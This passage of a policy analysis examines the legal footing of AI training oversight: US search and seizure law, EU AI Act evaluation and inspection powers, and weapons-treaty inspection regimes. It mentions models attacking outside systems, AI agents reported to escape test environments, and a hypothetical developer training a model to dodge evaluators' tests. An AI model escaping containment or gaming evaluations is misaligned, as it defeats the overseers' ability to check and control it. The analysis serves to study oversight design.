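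A law that does not mention prior review may still survive if companies can get that review through ordinary court procedures. Schwab, Cosgrove and Leon (2026), in *Brief of the Liberty Justice Center as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, describe two such rulings from 2025. In one, a federal appeals court set aside a decision against a Texas law on inspecting company records, because the state's highest court had since explained that companies could ask a judge for protection before complying. In the other, New York landlords could already go to state court to challenge demands for rental information. An AI statute should still state the right to prior review explicitly, if only to avoid years of argument about whether it exists.

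### The lobster boats

The nearest case to continuous monitoring of AI chips concerns Maine's requirement that lobstermen with federal permits carry a GPS tracker on their boats. *Brief in Opposition* (Frey, Wright and Dafoe, 2026), the state's written argument to the Supreme Court, says the tracker records the boat's position once a minute when it is moving and once every six hours when it is moored, even if the owner is using the boat for a private trip. The data help officials manage the lobster stock and protect right whales, which can get tangled in fishing lines.

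Frank Thompson, a lobsterman, argued that the state's tracking was an unreasonable search, but the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him in *Thompson v. Wilson* in November 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 5 October 2026, as AP's *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman* reported, so the state can track about 1,200 lobstermen. The refusal does not mean the Supreme Court agreed with the ruling, which binds only federal courts in a few New England states and Puerto Rico.

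The case was simpler than an AI case would be because each side conceded a point. Maine accepted that tracking was a search, and the lobstermen accepted that their industry was closely regulated, according to the opinion, which Thompson's lawyers reproduced in their *Appendix* (2026). Thompson tried to withdraw his concession on appeal, but the court did not let him. The ruling therefore does not help decide whether AI training is closely regulated.

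The decision is more useful on how intrusive a monitoring device can be. Thompson argued that constant tracking was unnecessary because Maine could record positions less often, or only when boats were fishing for lobster in federal waters. The court replied that the necessity requirement applied only to searching without a warrant. The method of searching had to serve the state's interest reasonably, but it did not have to be the least intrusive one. If other courts agree, legislators who want AI inspectors to use the least intrusive means will have to write that requirement into the law.

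The court also had to decide whether a continuous search could satisfy *Burger*'s third condition. According to Courthouse News, the court acknowledged that constant tracking tested the limits on time, but thought that "mindless tracking devices" removed the danger that officials would abuse their discretion. The rule covered the whole industry, and the trackers sent only the time and the boat's position. Lobster fishing also has no fixed hours to which the state could confine its tracking.

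Critics think this reasoning has no obvious limit. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could copy the scheme and track other closely regulated industries without a judge's oversight. Schwab and colleagues object that a fishing agency can track an honest lobsterman indefinitely, while the police need a warrant to track a suspect's movements in detail. They also argue that *Patel*'s right to prior review applies even in closely regulated industries, although the First Circuit had applied a more relaxed standard to such industries. The Liberty Justice Center later withdrew Schwab and colleagues' brief, according to the docket in the Supreme Court's *No. 25-1105* (2026).

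A meter that recorded only the power use of chips, in every data centre above a certain size, would be quite similar to Maine's tracker. A device that copied training code would be different because it would reveal far more than one kind of fact. The fisheries commission had also explained that it needed a reading every minute to distinguish fishing from travelling. An AI authority should be able to give an equally specific reason for the measurements it wants, and a court less sympathetic than the First Circuit would probably ask for one.

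### When a compute provider becomes the government's agent

An authority could avoid many of these problems by asking the compute provider for information about its customer. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a provider can examine its own systems without a warrant. But a company that searches mainly to help the government can become its agent, and the Fourth Amendment then applies to the company's search too (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*).

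Lower courts use several tests to decide whether a company's search counts as government action. Some ask whether the government knew about the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help officials or to serve its own ends. Others look for links to the government, such as a law that compelled the search.

Most of the cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they discover them, but does not require platforms to search for them. Several appeals courts have therefore held that platforms that scan for the images voluntarily are not government agents. In one case, Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose was enough.

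By the same reasoning, a provider that reports the chip hours on a customer's bill has done nothing new for the government, because it already had to count them for billing. If a law required the provider to read customers' training data, which its own terms generally forbid, it would be hard to find a business purpose for the search. The reasoning might also apply to private auditors if a law specified what they must examine and required them to report their findings to the authority.

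A provider's software may flag a suspicious run without any employee looking at the customer's files. Lu reports that appeals courts disagree about whether an official may then open such files without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has held in a case about abuse images that an official who does so goes beyond the company's own search. An authority there would be wise to treat the alert as grounds for seeking a warrant.

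### Usage figures and encrypted files

A customer can object to a search only if the customer had a reasonable expectation of privacy in what the officials obtained. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the numbers a person dialled, which the telephone company recorded for its own business. The Court distinguished those numbers from what the callers said.

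Lu argues that the number of chips a customer rents and the length of the rental are like the numbers a caller dials, while training data and code are like the conversation. The Fourth Amendment therefore probably does not protect the usage figures, but it may well protect the files, especially if the customer has encrypted them. Some providers let customers keep the only key, so the provider cannot read the files.

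A later ruling slightly weakens the first half of this argument. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that police had conducted a search when they took phone location data from Google's database to look for a bank robber. Fritze (2026), in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*, reported that the lower court had found no search, partly because people generally let technology companies collect such data voluntarily. The ruling is limited to location data, and a monthly total of chip hours reveals very little about anyone's private life. But an authority that asked for detailed records of when and where each engineer logged in would have a weaker legal position than one that asked for the total.

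The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared it to writing in code or in a foreign language, neither of which the Fourth Amendment has traditionally protected. If the police lawfully obtain a letter in Hungarian, they do not need a second warrant to have it translated. On this view, an authority that lawfully held a developer's encrypted files could decrypt them without a further search.

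Other scholars reply that encryption differs from a foreign language because a translator can read Hungarian but nobody can guess a modern encryption key. They compare encryption to locking a briefcase, which courts have accepted as evidence that the owner expected privacy. Lu adds that recent Supreme Court decisions on mobile phones have treated large stores of digital data differently from physical objects. The Court has not decided the question.

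The disagreement matters less for training rules than it might seem. Even if Kerr is right, the authority still needs a lawful way to obtain the files. It also could not realistically break the encryption, so it has to compel someone with the key to provide access.

### Judging capabilities and forcing decryption

The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 shows how a reporting duty can go too far. It would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers, and it would have required American compute providers to report when they knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model with capabilities usable in malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses. The proposal implemented parts of Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked, and of an order from President Trump's first term.

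Because the duty applied only to runs the provider knew about, Lu thinks it would not have made providers government agents. The names and payment details also raise few problems under the First Amendment. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court set a lenient test for laws that make businesses disclose information. The information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and the duty must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. A statement that a customer used 20,000 chips for 60 days should pass this test.

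To state that a customer's model could help someone attack a computer network, the provider would have to predict what the model could do and decide which uses were malicious. The proposal let the Secretary of Commerce determine which capabilities counted. Lu argues that such a judgement may not be "purely factual", so a court might apply a much stricter test. A practical objection is that the provider often cannot see the model. Requiring providers to report only compute and identity would avoid both problems, but it would give the government less information about the danger.

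The government might also order cloud providers to build a way into their customers' encrypted files. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and Lu argues that forcing a company to write decryption software would make it express a view it rejects. Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise their customers privacy, and they would have to write code that broke that promise. To justify such an order, the government would have to show that it served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored. An order that opened every customer's files would probably be too broad, because only a tiny share of those files could concern a dangerous model.

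This is the least certain part of Lu's argument. Other scholars think that code that merely performs a function is not speech, and most people would see a decryption tool as functional rather than as expressing an opinion. In the best-known dispute, in 2016, the FBI wanted Apple's help getting into an iPhone that a terrorism suspect had used. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) recounts that the FBI found another way into the phone before a court could settle whether Apple could be forced to help.

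An authority can avoid most of this argument by asking the developer, rather than its cloud company, for the files. The developer has the decryption key and can supply readable files without anyone building a back door. It cannot refuse by invoking the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, which does not cover companies. It could still object that the demand was too broad, but a judge could narrow it.

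Checks run on the chips could reduce the demand further. Bernabei and colleagues suggest built-in software should collect only a few critical facts, such as whether a run has passed a compute threshold. They also mention snapshots of the model's weights, which would be a poor choice unless the chip recorded only a hash of them.

### Trade secrets as property

The government may have to pay compensation if a lawful inspection destroys a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had given research data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its products approved. Congress later allowed the agency to use the data when considering rivals' applications, and to disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets recognised by state law are property, so the Fifth Amendment can require compensation when the government takes them.

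Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's property depended largely on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978, the law set out in advance how the agency would use and disclose the data. A company that submitted data after that accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its pesticide, so it could not claim a taking.

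The distinction between filing and publication matters because a trade secret's value comes from competitors not knowing it. If a secret training method is worth $200 million, a developer that describes it to an agency in confidence keeps nearly all of that value, but publication could destroy it in a day. New York's law is therefore easier to defend because it allows trade secrets to be redacted from public reports.

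A law that required developers to publish their training methods merely to stay in business could face a serious takings claim despite *Monsanto*, even if it gave years of notice. In that case, the company received a government licence in return for its data, whereas developers in the United States can generally release a model without one. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat the ordinary sale of raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand property.

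*Monsanto* also limits the remedies available to a developer. The Court would not block the disclosure programme because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. A developer might therefore be paid for a lost secret, but only after its rivals had obtained it.

### Legal footing of common demands

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases above, and few of them have been tested on AI.

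| Type of demand | Likely legal footing | Design change that strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports its compute to an agency | Strong, because the figure is factual | Define which compute counts and keep the inputs confidential |
| Provider reports a customer's identity and chip hours | Fairly strong | Ask only for totals that the provider already records |
| Provider judges what a customer's model can do | Weak, because the answer is partly opinion | Use a compute threshold, and ask the developer for its test results |
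| Developer hands over logs or code | Good if the demand is specific | Let a judge review it before any penalty, and require an early hash of the logs |
| Inspectors enter a data centre | Good with a warrant, doubtful without one | Choose sites by a neutral plan or at random |
| A meter monitors chips continuously | Uncertain, since *Thompson* concerned a closely regulated industry | Record one kind of data, cover every large data centre, and fix the timing in law |
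| Provider builds a way into encrypted files | Weak and untested | Make the developer supply the specific files |
| Developer publishes its training methods | Weak if they are trade secrets | Replace publication with a confidential filing, or allow redactions |

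## How the European Union's inspection powers work

European Union law specifies much of what American courts would have to work out case by case. Under the AI Act, only the European Commission may enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The Commission can start by requesting documents and can go as far as imposing a fine or removing a model from the market. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedural details.

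### One case from complaint to fine

Suppose the developer that reported 8 × 10^25 FLOP sells its model in Europe. That figure is far above the EU threshold, so the developer has to test the model and reduce its risks, whether or not the true figure was above 10^26. A Danish company that sells scheduling software built on the model finds that the model tried to break into another firm's server. The Act allows businesses that build on a model to complain to the Commission, and the company does so.

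The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards, or go straight to a request for information under Article 91. The Commission does not need a complaint or a suspicion to send one. It can ask for the documents the developer already has to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

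If the Commission asks for the results of every test of the model's hacking ability, the developer can ask for more time or argue that some of the results are irrelevant to compliance. It can probably also refuse to give answers that admit a breach. The EU's Court of Justice allowed this in *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, but held that a company must still hand over facts and documents. Article 91 does not mention an appeal, so a developer that refuses a request may have to defend its refusal when the Commission tries to fine it.

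If a developer answers a request for documents with a two-page summary saying that its model passed, the AI Office may need more information. Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered is not enough to assess compliance. It may also evaluate a model without first requesting documents to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission then orders access to the model in a decision that gives reasons and sets a deadline.

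The developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul that decision. The decision stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it, so the evaluation may be over before the court rules.

Suppose the evaluators find that the model attacks outside systems in 4% of their tests. If this finding raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to require the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary, the Commission can also restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The developer can argue that a milder measure would be enough, or offer commitments. If the Commission accepts the commitments, it can make them binding and close the matter. A developer may prefer to offer commitments because it can then propose the remedy itself.

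Article 93 lets the Commission demand compliance with the duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation without evaluating the model, but it does not list the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission apparently has to evaluate a model before it can order better safeguards, though it does not need an evaluation to fine the developer for breaching Article 55.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and a breach seems likely at first sight.

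To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting evidence. Article 101 gives four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request properly, failing to carry out a measure and refusing access to the model. The Commission must also show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

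A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million on any of these grounds. It could therefore face a large fine over the two-page summary even if the model turned out to be safe. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the developer has made. The developer can appeal, but the Court of Justice may increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

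The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A developer would be wise to keep its test records for at least that long.

### How deep the access can go

Article 92 mentions access through APIs (interfaces that let outside software use a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Implementing Regulation adds the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This access may match or exceed what the developer's employees have. The developer must also remove technical constraints that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

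These terms are stronger than those voluntary assessors have had so far, but the access must suit the evaluation's aims, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions. For example, evaluators testing whether a released model attacks other systems need the released version, its filters and perhaps a version without filters, but they have no obvious need for the code of the developer's next model.

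Article 92 lets the Commission examine a model, which is not quite the same as investigating how a company trained it. Neither Article 92 nor the Implementing Regulation gives evaluators a right to interview engineers. The Commission can request training records and written explanations under Article 91, but it would depend on the developer's answers. This limit would matter most for a ban on a training method.

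The Commission's most unusual power is to make the developer switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

An evaluator has good reason to keep the developer from seeing what it tests. Suppose the Commission's experts give the model 500 tasks that involve breaking into hospital networks. A developer that could read the logs would know what the experts suspected, and could train the model overnight to refuse those tasks. The model would then pass the rest of the evaluation but remain just as dangerous if used against a power station. Uuk (2026) supported the power for this reason in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

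However, developers also use logs to detect theft. If a criminal took over an evaluator's account while logging was off, the developer might not discover that someone had copied the weights, or be able to prove who had done it. The developer would also have no record of its own to use in disputing the evaluators' results.

The words "to the extent necessary" allow a compromise. The developer could keep a monitor that measures only how much data leaves its servers. A copy of a large model's weights takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so the monitor would probably detect the theft of the weights without revealing any questions. A third party could also hold a full encrypted log and open it only if someone suspected a leak or disputed a result. The Implementing Regulation does not require either safeguard, so a developer would have to ask for them when the Commission drafts its decision.

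### Who may see the secrets

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. In judging their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI developer. It must also consider their contracts with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. These ties count against an expert but are not automatically disqualifying. Accenture, for example, would have to explain its work for Anthropic.

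Experts must declare their interests, promise confidentiality and maintain adequate security. The developer can object to an expert by giving the Commission its reasons. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets or whose independence is in serious doubt.

A harder problem arises when the accused developer defends itself, because it needs to see the evidence and the Commission's file may contain other companies' secrets. In the imagined case, the file might include the Danish company's customer contracts and a rival developer's description of its safety tests. Giving the accused developer the rival's methods would harm a company that had only answered a request.

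Under the Implementing Regulation, the developer receives the documents cited in the preliminary findings, with business secrets blacked out. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the whole file without redactions, except for the authorities' internal papers. They may not work for the developer or tell it what they have read. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, that person and the developer must inform the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these outsiders.

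Companies that submit documents must identify any secrets in them and may have to justify each claim of secrecy. If they do not, the Commission may treat the information as public. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, it must warn the company, which has a week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure, but at least another week must pass before the information is disclosed. The company could use that week to ask a court for an urgent suspension.

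This arrangement protects secrets from competitors fairly well, but it makes it harder for the developer to defend itself. The developer's own engineers understand the model best, but they cannot read the unredacted evidence. An outside expert who finds a mistake in that evidence may be unable to ask them about it.

### What campaigners and industry wanted changed

The Commission published a draft of these rules in March 2026 and invited comments until 9 April. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the broad access, the interim measures and the five-year limit, but asked for seven changes, few of which appear in the final text.

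| What the institute wanted | What the final text does |
|---|---|
| Stricter rules on experts' independence | Partly met. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission may dismiss them. But they may join a developer as soon as their work ends. |
| Interim measures that clearly cover released models and remain available after proceedings open | Not met. The power still applies only before proceedings open, and the text does not mention released models. |
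| Secrecy for the identity of businesses that complain | Not expressly met. The general protection for confidential information might cover it. |
| Rules for periodic penalties, which grow until a company complies | Not met. The text mentions these penalties but sets no grounds or amounts. |
| Published summaries of evaluations, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Not met. |
| Enough time for thorough evaluations | Not met. The text sets no minimum. |
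| Access to the model both with and without its safeguards | Not stated, but the right to weights and employee-level access probably covers it. |

The lack of protection for complainants' identities is probably the easiest omission to fix. The Danish company depends on the developer for its product. Uuk points out that a developer could retaliate by raising the price or cutting off access, and fear of this could stop businesses from complaining. The Commission would then lose one of its least intrusive sources of information.

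Industry groups thought the draft went too far. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, wanted "significant improvements" in three areas. BSA (2026), a trade group for business software companies, listed the scope of the access powers as its first concern and compared it with the wording of Article 92.

An implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot add powers the law does not contain, and Article 92 of the AI Act provides for access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Access to the weights is easy to defend on this wording, since they are the model. Access to the hosting infrastructure is more doubtful, because the same servers may hold customers' conversations and other models. Employee-level access is broader still, as a senior engineer may be able to open almost every project in the company.

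The Commission can answer that any access must suit the evaluation's aims and that its decision must list the components it wants. This answer is reasonable if the decisions are specific, but a court might well find that a decision simply ordering "all levels of access granted to employees" went beyond the Act. The final text kept the disputed list, so a developer that objects will have to do so in court.

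The draft gave developers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), and the final text gives them at least 21. Three weeks is still short for a company that must explain months of training to officials. The Commission may set a longer period, and probably should in a technical case. The 50-page limit is less of a burden because evidence in annexes does not count toward it.

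### Can officials enter the building?

Articles 91 to 93 do not give the Commission a power to enter a developer's premises. If a developer refuses access to its model, the Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model, but it cannot use the police to enter the data centre.

The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, introduced a power of entry that covers certain AI systems, meaning the products built on models, rather than the models themselves. Article 75a allows the AI Office to inspect the business premises of the companies responsible for these systems. Under Article 75, they include products whose maker also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and AI systems built into very large online platforms. Officials may copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and can call on national authorities, including the police, if the company resists.

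If a developer sells a chatbot based on its own model, this distinction would let officials enter its Dublin office to check whether the chatbot obeys the Act's rules for AI systems, but not to check whether the developer had tested the model properly.

| EU law | Whom it covers | Can the Commission enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law (Regulation 1/2003) | Any company suspected of a breach | Yes. With a judge's approval, it can also enter managers' and employees' homes. |
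| Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | Yes, and it can demand explanations of their algorithms. |
| AI Act, rules for AI systems | Makers of products based on their own models, and systems in very large platforms | Yes, at business premises in the EU. |
| AI Act, rules for models | Developers of general-purpose models | No. It can order access to the model. |

Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the inspection powers then under negotiation as comparable to those in competition law. In competition cases, officials arrive without warning because cartel members would otherwise destroy their emails. In 2008 the Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million for obstruction over a broken seal on a room where inspectors had stored documents overnight.

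The case for surprise visits is weaker for model developers than for cartels. A cartel's agreement may be recorded in only a few messages, while a large training run leaves logs, bills and checkpoints in many places. A surprise visit would help most if the Commission suspected that a developer was destroying test records or hiding a forbidden method.

A power to enter buildings would also be of little use if the data centre were in Texas, because EU officials could not exercise it there. An order for remote access can work wherever the developer keeps the model, because a developer that refuses risks a fine and the loss of the European market. Lacking a power of entry therefore matters less for the Commission than it would for a competition authority.

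### Proportionality and the protection of business premises

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, the home and communications. Any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, respect their essence and be proportionate. A measure is proportionate if it can achieve a legitimate aim, no equally effective measure would be less burdensome, and the burden is not excessive compared with the aim.

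The European legal test includes whether a less intrusive measure would be equally effective, unlike the test in the American lobster-boat case. In the imagined case, the Commission should ask for the full transcripts of the developer's tests before it demands the weights. If the transcripts clearly answered the question, an order for the weights would probably be unlawful. If the Commission had reason to think the developer had staged the tests, the transcripts would not be an equally effective check, and the Commission could justify a deeper inspection.

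European courts took time to decide how far these rights protect companies. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), a chemical company turned away competition inspectors. The Court of Justice held that the protection of the home did not extend to business premises, but that companies were still protected against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. In *Colas Est v France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to respect for the home can cover a company's offices. It found that French officials had breached this right by raiding road-building firms under very wide powers without a judge's warrant.

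Even so, EU law does not always require a judge to approve an inspection in advance. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that full court review afterwards can be enough. But it annulled two of the three inspection decisions because, before the first visit, the Commission had told its officials about a separate suspicion that the first decision did not mention. By the same reasoning, officials who entered the Dublin office to inspect a chatbot could not use the visit to search for evidence about the model's training.

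Under Article 75a, the AI Office must apply for a judge's authorisation if national law requires it. The judge checks that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask why the office suspects a breach and how serious it is. But the judge cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the inspection decision is lawful.

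This gives a company less protection in advance than an American business has under *Patel*, which provides a right to prior review. A European developer may have to give evaluators access to its systems before the Court rules on its challenge. If the developer wins, the Court could stop the Commission from using what it found, but the evaluators would still know the developer's methods.

### Enforcement since August 2026

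The Commission has so far relied on the mildest of these powers, the request for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which may be when the Commission announced the requests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties.

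The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer because, under the rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request. Article 91 has no such exception, so a model developer must reply whatever the title.

One set of requests concerned security, testing by outside experts and monitoring of models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the Commission did not name the recipients.

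On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

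If she is right, more requests for information will not be enough, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. The Commission would have to examine the models or the monitoring systems itself. It is building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If evaluators ran a model from its weights there, the weights would have to leave the developer's servers, and the Commission would become another target for thieves.

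By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 or any fine under Article 101. Virkkunen has said that requests for information always come first and that investigations are possible. The lack of fines after four months is weak evidence about whether the system works, because the Commission has to analyse a developer's answers and hear the developer before fining it.

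The AI Office is also still working out how to use deep access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside a developer. It asked whether these evaluators should see training data, monitoring systems and models used only within the company, how long they should stay, and when a developer may redact their reports.

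## What two weapons treaties did about intrusive inspection

Governments had to decide how closely to inspect private industry long before anyone regulated AI training. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Its members spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in July 2001. Chemical plants and biological laboratories both hold valuable secrets and can be used for lawful work or for weapons, so comparing the two treaties may show why governments accept intrusive inspection in one field and refuse it in another.

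### Routine inspections of chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member country declares its relevant plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the declarations. The convention sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and their closest ingredients, which have few lawful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some lawful uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. A fourth group covers plants that make most other organic chemicals.

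Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, compared the limits on inspecting each group with the number of sites open to inspection in 1998:

| Group | Sites open to inspection | Normal length of a visit | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 | As long as necessary | None |
| Schedule 2 | 119 | Up to 96 hours | Two visits per site |
| Schedule 3 | 329 | Up to 24 hours | Two visits per site, and a national limit |
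| Other organic chemicals | 3,314 | Up to 24 hours | Two visits per site, and a national limit |

The number of visits a country can receive each year is limited to three plus 5% of the number of its declared sites, with a total cap of 20. A country with 100 declared sites can receive eight visits a year, and one with 1,000 can receive 20. The few plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals receive the most intrusive inspections, while a maker of ordinary solvents may go many years before it receives a one-day visit.

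The convention also has thresholds, like the laws on AI training. A plant has to declare its production of a Schedule 2 chemical only if it reaches a kilogram, 100 kilograms or a tonne, depending on the chemical. A plant that could make a listed chemical but does not make it has nothing to declare either.

By August 2015, the OPCW had completed 3,000 inspections of the chemical industry (Diplomat Magazine, 2015), or about 160 a year. Inspectors learn little from these visits about what a government might be hiding elsewhere. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme, but OPCW (2026) reported new evidence that Syria's former government had withheld information about the programme's extent. In November 2025 and January 2026, OPCW teams visited eight locations that Syria had never declared and took 15 samples at three of them. Syria's new government helped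 the teams, but inspectors cannot normally count on such help.

### How managed access works

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The inspected country must then show that it is keeping the convention, but it may protect unrelated secrets. This arrangement is called managed access. Suppose a government believes that a pesticide factory abroad is making nerve agent:

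1. **The government makes a request.** It names the site and explains its suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a frivolous or abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.
2. **The inspectors travel.** The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival. Only inspectors designated for challenge inspections may take part, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.
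3. **The two sides settle the boundary.** The country may propose a different perimeter from the one in the request. While they negotiate, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site, so that nobody drives away with the evidence.
4. **The factory's staff give a briefing.** They describe the site and its hazards, and the inspectors draw up a plan.
5. **The two sides negotiate access to each area.** The country must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival. It may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may let the inspectors choose a few rooms instead of seeing them all. It may also limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present.
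6. **The country offers other evidence for anything it withholds.** If the inspectors cannot enter a room, for example, it has to make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the room contains no weapons.
7. **The inspectors leave.** They have up to 84 hours on the site unless the country agrees to more.

Because of the limit on samples, the test reveals little except a breach. Inspectors learn whether the factory has handled a nerve agent or its ingredients, but not the recipe for its new pesticide.

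The chemical industry helped develop the convention's confidentiality safeguards, according to Rosenberg's article *Allergic Reaction*, written shortly before the American decision of 2001. Governments tested inspections at real sites during the negotiations, and the British government consulted its chemical industry intensively before the convention took effect, according to the UK energy department, DESNZ. The resulting annex on confidential information is as binding as the convention's main articles, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains. Companies also had a commercial reason to want their countries to join, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it.

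No member appears to have requested a challenge inspection. In the convention's early years, the United States and Cuba accused other members of breaches without requesting one, and some officials feared that the power to do so would stop deterring breaches if it went unused. The threat of an inspection may still have some effect, but nobody has tested under hostile conditions whether managed access can both protect a company's secrets and expose a breach. The evidence that managed access can do both comes from trials and from routine visits, which most plants have no reason to resist.

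### The biological weapons protocol

The draft protocol of 2001 borrowed much of this design. Countries would have declared the sites most useful to someone making biological weapons. Inspectors would have visited some of those sites at random, made further visits to clear up doubts about a declaration, and investigated suspected breaches. By 25 July, more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had spoken in favour of using the draft as the basis for a final agreement. That day, Ambassador Donald Mahley announced that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes.

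His speech, the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), gave two main reasons. The first was that inspections would not find cheats. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of plants make them, with equipment that inspectors can recognise. An undeclared plant of that kind is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors would visit a random sample of an almost random list, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. Mahley added that his government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

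The second reason was that inspectors might learn defence and business secrets. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme, and a full account of it could show an enemy where the defences were weak. Inspectors could also infer business secrets just by looking around a plant, since its capacity indicates the size of its market and the layout of its equipment may explain why it is efficient. The protocol's safeguards let companies hide these things, but Mahley feared that a company that used the safeguards heavily would look guilty, and that a competitor or hostile government could exploit the suspicion.

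The protocol's defenders disputed nearly all of this. Pearson and colleagues replied that the negotiators had deliberately limited declarations to the most relevant sites. National surveys had found 30 to 50 such sites in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 across the five Nordic countries. They also pointed out that chemical declarations are incomplete too, and that Iraq's methods of making chemical weapons had not followed the Western pattern that Mahley described.

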